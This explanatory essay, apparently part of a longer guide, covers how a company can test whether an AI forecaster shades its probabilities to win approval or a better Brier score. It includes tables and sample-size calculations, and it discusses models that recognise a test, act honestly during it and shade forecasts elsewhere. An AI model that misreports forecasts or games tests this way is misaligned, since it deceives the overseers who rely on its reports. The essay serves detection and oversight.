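In the last column, every machine has a different forecast, so the operator can tell their conditions apart. But the machine at 40% gets less maintenance than before, and the machines at 50% and 60% get some they wouldn't otherwise have received. Errors also grow, because the operator has to double each forecast's distance from 70% to recover the machine's condition. An error of three points in the forecast becomes six. If maintenance closed nine-tenths of the gap instead of half, the same error would become 30 points.

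Many decisions can't be gradual. A board either replaces its chief executive or doesn't, and stopping a production line costs the same no matter how small the repair is. Birchler and Facchinetti find that a fixed cost like this makes the best response jump at some point, which brings the ambiguity back.

For decisions of this kind, human review makes most sense where the forecast is ambiguous. In the factory, a forecast below 50% always means that the machine needs a repair, and one of 70% or more always means that it doesn't. The operator can act directly on forecasts in those ranges and send inspectors to the machines with forecasts in between. The inspectors shouldn't see the forecasts, and they should also visit some machines with forecasts outside the ambiguous range, so that a visit doesn't reveal which range the forecast is in. If the AI is told about this policy and the inspectors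 are accurate to within 10 points, its forecasts can be correct and the machines that need repairs get them.

The inspectors may not stay that accurate. Bond and colleagues suggest that company directors now rely more on share prices because more of them come from outside the firm and know little about its operations. In the model, those directors are also the least able to interpret the price. A factory with a reliable AI could end up in the same position. It might stop replacing inspectors who retire, and those who remain would examine fewer machines and get less practice. If their errors grew from eight points to 15, they could no longer tell a sound machine from a failing one with the same forecast. The AI's past record wouldn't show this problem, because it dates from when the inspectors were good.

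A second AI trained on the same maintenance records would be a poor substitute for the inspectors, since it would probably share the first one's mistakes. The company would do better to have inspectors estimate the condition of a random sample of machines every month, and take some of those machines apart to see how far off the estimates were. This would keep the inspectors in practice and measure their error. If the error rises above half the effect of a repair, the operator should stop relying on their judgement for the ambiguous machines until it improves.

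## Testing a forecaster for shading

Suppose a company has followed an AI's launch forecasts for three years, and launches given a 60% chance of success have succeeded 60% of the time. That record would look the same if the forecasts had helped cause the results. It also leaves out every launch the company stopped because of a low forecast.

As described earlier, van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a medical model can rank patients more accurately because doctors withhold useful treatment from those it predicts will do badly. The same improvement in accuracy could also come from better care. If a hospital that had given a useful treatment to nobody began giving it to the patients with the best outlook, the model would rank patients better because those patients would live longer. Someone who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell which of these happened.

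*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of forecasts that nobody can check. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. These might include people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

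Five tests can tell the company more:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a random share of forecasts | Whether forecasts change outcomes, and whether they are accurate | Why a forecast is wrong |
| Change the stated decision rule | Forecasts that move to obtain a decision | Shading by a model that takes no notice of the rule |
| State the true probability and vary the gain | Willingness to misreport for a reward | Goals that the test doesn't mention |
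| Count forecasts near the threshold | Exaggeration just large enough to clear it | Lies in both directions that cancel out |
| Compare related forecasts | A false answer that other answers contradict | Consistent lies |

### Withholding forecasts at random

The AI makes a forecast for every launch, but a computer hides a random half of the forecasts from the managers, who decide about those launches without them. Apart from chance, the two groups of launches then differ only in whether the managers saw the forecast.

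Take the launch whose true chance of success is 42% plus 0.3 times the forecast, and suppose again that managers who see no forecast spend as they would after one of 40%. Here is what the company would find with three kinds of forecaster:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Success rate if managers read it | Success rate if it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, expects managers to read it | 60% | 60% | 54% |
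| Honest, predicts what happens if nobody reads it | 54% | 58.2% | 54% |
| Shades to improve its Brier score | 67.5% | 62.3% | 54% |

An honest forecast matches one of the two success rates, depending on which question the AI answered. The shaded forecast matches neither, but a forecast from an AI that was simply too optimistic would also match neither.

The hidden group also includes some launches that a pessimistic forecast would have stopped. If the managers approve these launches on their own judgement and most succeed, the company learns that the AI's forecasts for them were too pessimistic.

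Hospitals have run this kind of test. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, in which an AI read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The warnings covered only a randomly chosen group of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials, reports that 3.6% of that group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI had rated as high-risk, whose death rate was about 31% lower with the warnings.

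A doctor who gets warnings about some patients may start to treat similar patients differently, which would make the comparison less clear. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which doctors can use the model, which reduces this problem. They caution against simply comparing results before and after a model is introduced, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

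Any harm from the test falls on the people who go without a forecast. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues weigh this harm for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. If the hospital later updates the score using data from women whose doctors saw it, the new version will underestimate the danger, because many high-risk women took aspirin, which lowered their risk. Women who were scored but took no aspirin can't replace a random group that goes without scores, because most of them had low scores.

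Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen group size, the total cost grows much more slowly than the population, so a population 1,000 times as large would have about 100 times the cost. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that using only volunteers could bias the new scores and that withholding scores without consent could damage patients' trust.

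### How many cases the company needs

Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between the two groups, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the success rates are *a* and *b*, each group needs about

7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

launches. For rates of 60% and 55%, this is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530. For rates of 60% and 65% it is about 1,470, so a five-point difference near 60% takes roughly 1,500 launches in each group.

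A company with 100 launches a year would need 30 years to complete this comparison. After one year, with 50 launches in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points between the groups. Checking the shaded forecast of 67.5% against the true success rate of 62.3% would be quicker, but would still take about 650 launches whose forecasts the managers had read.

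The company could instead measure how the forecasts change its managers' decisions. Suppose a high forecast raises the budget by $100,000 on average, and budgets otherwise have a standard deviation of about $200,000. Detecting this effect takes only 63 launches with high forecasts in each group. If half the launches get high forecasts, the company would have enough in two and a half years. It should analyse low forecasts separately, because they may cut budgets by as much as high forecasts raise them, leaving the overall average unchanged.

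Thirty similar companies that use the same version of the AI could also pool their launches and finish the full test in a year. A company that can't do this can still use the other four tests, which don't require waiting for outcomes.

### Changing the decision rule

The company gives the AI the same facts about a launch in two separate sessions. In one, the company says that managers approve launches when the forecast is at least 60%, and in the other, at least 80%. In both, it asks for the chance of success if the launch goes ahead with a fixed budget, so the approval rule doesn't affect the correct answer.

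A forecaster that will exaggerate by up to 20 points to win approval, like the product manager in the earlier example, will shift its forecast with the threshold. If its estimate is 65%, it will report 65% in the first session and 80% in the second.

Language models can also react to irrelevant numbers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made a model's share-price forecasts less consistent with one another. The company therefore needs a control session that mentions 80% in an unrelated remark. Launches with an estimate of 90% are also useful, because a model that drifts towards any number it reads would lower its forecast towards 80%, while one that shades its forecasts to get approval would have no reason to.

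Each version needs many runs because a model's forecasts for the same case vary. Smolin and Wilder (2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*) found in two models that about half of this variation came from the reasoning the model happened to write before forecasting.

If the forecast doesn't move, the AI may be honest or may have ignored the rule. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), open models learned their chance of being right and the minimum chance at which they should answer. When that minimum rose by 40 points, the level at which two families of models actually began to answer rose by only 7 to 31. The company should therefore also ask the AI what the managers will do in response to each forecast, to check that it has understood the rule.

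Another check is to compare the AI's forecast with its choices. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision with stated costs or betting odds. They looked for a single degree of belief that could explain all the answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

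This gives "what the AI believes" a measurable meaning. If a strong model reports 65% when approval is at stake, but elsewhere makes choices that make sense only at 50%, the company has reason to suspect shading. The same mismatch in a less capable model is weaker evidence of shading, because such models often act only at a higher probability when the same choice is worded as a bet.

### Stating the probability and varying the gain

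The company can test the AI on an invented launch, since it can't be sure what the AI's honest estimate for a real one is. It can state the chance of success outright, for example 45%, and vary only what the AI or its operator gains. One version might mention no reward, another a commission on approved launches, and a third a commission on cancelled ones. An honest forecast would be 45% in every version.

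Arghal and colleagues used this method in the delegation game described earlier, where the model often exaggerated. They also asked the model to estimate how much it would earn from each possible report, which helps show whether a false report was a calculated choice.

The company can test whether the AI shades its forecasts for accuracy in the same way. It tells the AI that the chance of success is 42% plus 0.3 times the probability it reports, and that its forecast will be graded by the Brier score. An honest forecaster reports 60%, and one that maximises its score reports 67.5%. If the AI kept answering close to 67.5%, an ordinary mistake would be unlikely to explain it.

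These versions also need controls. Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts became less consistent when the person asking mentioned having savings invested in the company, but also when the person mentioned drinking coffee that morning. A version without a commission should therefore include a note of similar length about something else.

A model may exaggerate in this test because it takes the commission as a cue to play a greedy salesman. A model with a real preference for approval might still report 45% because a lie would be obvious, and exaggerate only when nobody knows the right answer.

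### Counting forecasts near the threshold

If an AI exaggerates just enough to win approval, its forecasts will cluster at the threshold. Economists look for similar patterns in exam marks and benefit claims. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains that people who can't control their scores precisely should end up just above and just below a cut-off in roughly equal numbers.

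Suppose the threshold is 60%, and the company finds 40 forecasts just above it and 20 just below. If each forecast were equally likely to fall on either side, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. A company with 100 launches a year could collect 60 forecasts that close to the threshold within a few years.

Rounding can produce the same pattern. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six language models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up more than 78% of its answers. To test for this, the company could set the threshold at 63% instead. If forecasts of 63% and 64% then became common, rounding wouldn't explain the change.

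*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) points out that the usual statistical tests also assume a score that can take any value. For scores with only a moderate number of distinct values, *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) suggests that a test by Frandsen (2017) may work better.

An honest forecaster can also produce a jump if its forecasts include the effect of the decision. In the earlier factory example, a repair adds 20 points to the chance of any machine that starts below 50%. If machines were spread evenly across all conditions, honest forecasts would be twice as common just above 50% as just below it. The test therefore works best on forecasts of what will happen under one specified action.

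A smooth pattern doesn't prove honesty either. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) considers one teacher who lifts some pupils just over a pass mark and another who drops others just below it. The two groups could cancel out and leave the pattern smooth. The same could happen with the forecasts of an AI that favoured some products and opposed others.

### Checking whether related forecasts agree

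An AI that exaggerates a launch's chance of success may fail to adjust its answers to related questions. Suppose it gives a 65% chance that the product will sell at least 50,000 units and, in another session, a 45% chance that it will sell fewer. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar measured such contradictions in 15 models by asking about the next day's share returns, with each question in a separate session. In one unusually inconsistent case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance for the range next to it, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave an 81.67% chance for the two ranges combined.

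Someone could bet on each of the two ranges, bet against the combined range, and make about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked, whatever the share did. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and its guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. Raising the two separate forecasts by 1.1 points each and lowering the combined one by 1.1 points would make them consistent.

The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for the most consistent model and 20 cents for the least consistent, although none of them had anything to gain from a false forecast. So a contradiction alone is poor evidence of shading. The company should compare questions that affect the launch decision with similar questions that don't. If the contradictions are larger on the questions that affect the decision, and the errors mostly favour approval, shading becomes more likely.

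It should also ask the questions separately. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share to their main model at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. Asking the questions together is useful for getting better forecasts, but it would also help a dishonest forecaster keep its answers consistent. The method doesn't require outcomes, so it works even for launches that never happen. However, a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about everything.

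### Misleading scores and models that recognise a test

A vendor may offer a backtest as evidence of accuracy. In a backtest, the model forecasts events that have already happened, supposedly using only earlier information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how later information can get into these tests. Search engines return pages updated after the supposed forecast date, and models may know about events after their official training cut-off. A model can also appear to match human forecasters by copying their published odds.

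A test can reward a forecaster for gambling on one shared cause. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an evenly balanced election, and each event has a 90% chance if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. The honest forecast for every question is 50%, with a Brier loss of 0.25. A model that reports 90% for every question, as if the first party were certain to win, has an expected loss of 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses. Its average loss is much worse, at 0.41, but it beats the honest model half the time. If two vendors bet on opposite parties, an honest competitor will almost certainly lose to one of them.

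Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models do this. They recommend several test periods with different starting dates, so that one election affects only one of them. A company comparing launch forecasters should likewise avoid choosing one based on its performance in a single boom or recession.

Calibration can also mislead. If 100 cardinals could become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Paleka and colleagues compare this with a forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, so outcomes given a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, and the more useful forecaster looks less well calibrated.

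A model may also infer the answer from the fact that someone is testing it. In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have wondered whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that gets this question in a 2025 backtest, and knows the answer is already settled, can work out that it must be no.

A model that recognised a test for shading could report honestly during the test and shade its other forecasts. An invented launch with a stated probability and a commission is easy to recognise as a test. The company can make its tests less obvious by changing one detail in real launch files and mixing the altered files with ordinary requests. Withholding forecasts and counting forecasts near the threshold use real decisions, so there is no artificial case for the model to recognise.

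### What to do after a positive result

If the five tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest forecaster will fail at least one about 23% of the time. The company should therefore repeat a failed test on new cases. Meanwhile, it should stop automatically approving or cancelling launches based on the AI's forecast, and have people who haven't seen the forecast assess the launches.

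If the result holds up, the remedy depends on what changed the forecast. If it was a commission, the company should remove the commission from the AI's instructions and rerun the test. If the forecasts follow the threshold even when nobody has mentioned a reward, the preference may come from training. The company should then ask for the developer's training records and stop using that version for approvals. An AI that reports 67.5% in the Brier test needs a different question or score, since it would shade its forecast even with no stake in the launch. Contradictions that favour neither approval nor cancellation are probably ordinary errors, and asking related questions together may reduce them.

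The company should also review earlier decisions that relied on the AI, including decisions to cancel launches. If the AI's forecasts were biased towards cancellation, a small trial of some of the cancelled products may be the only way to find out what the company missed.

The developer shouldn't simply train the model on the failed cases until it passes, because the model might learn to recognise the test and keep shading its forecasts elsewhere. The company should keep some test cases secret from the developer and use them to test the next version.
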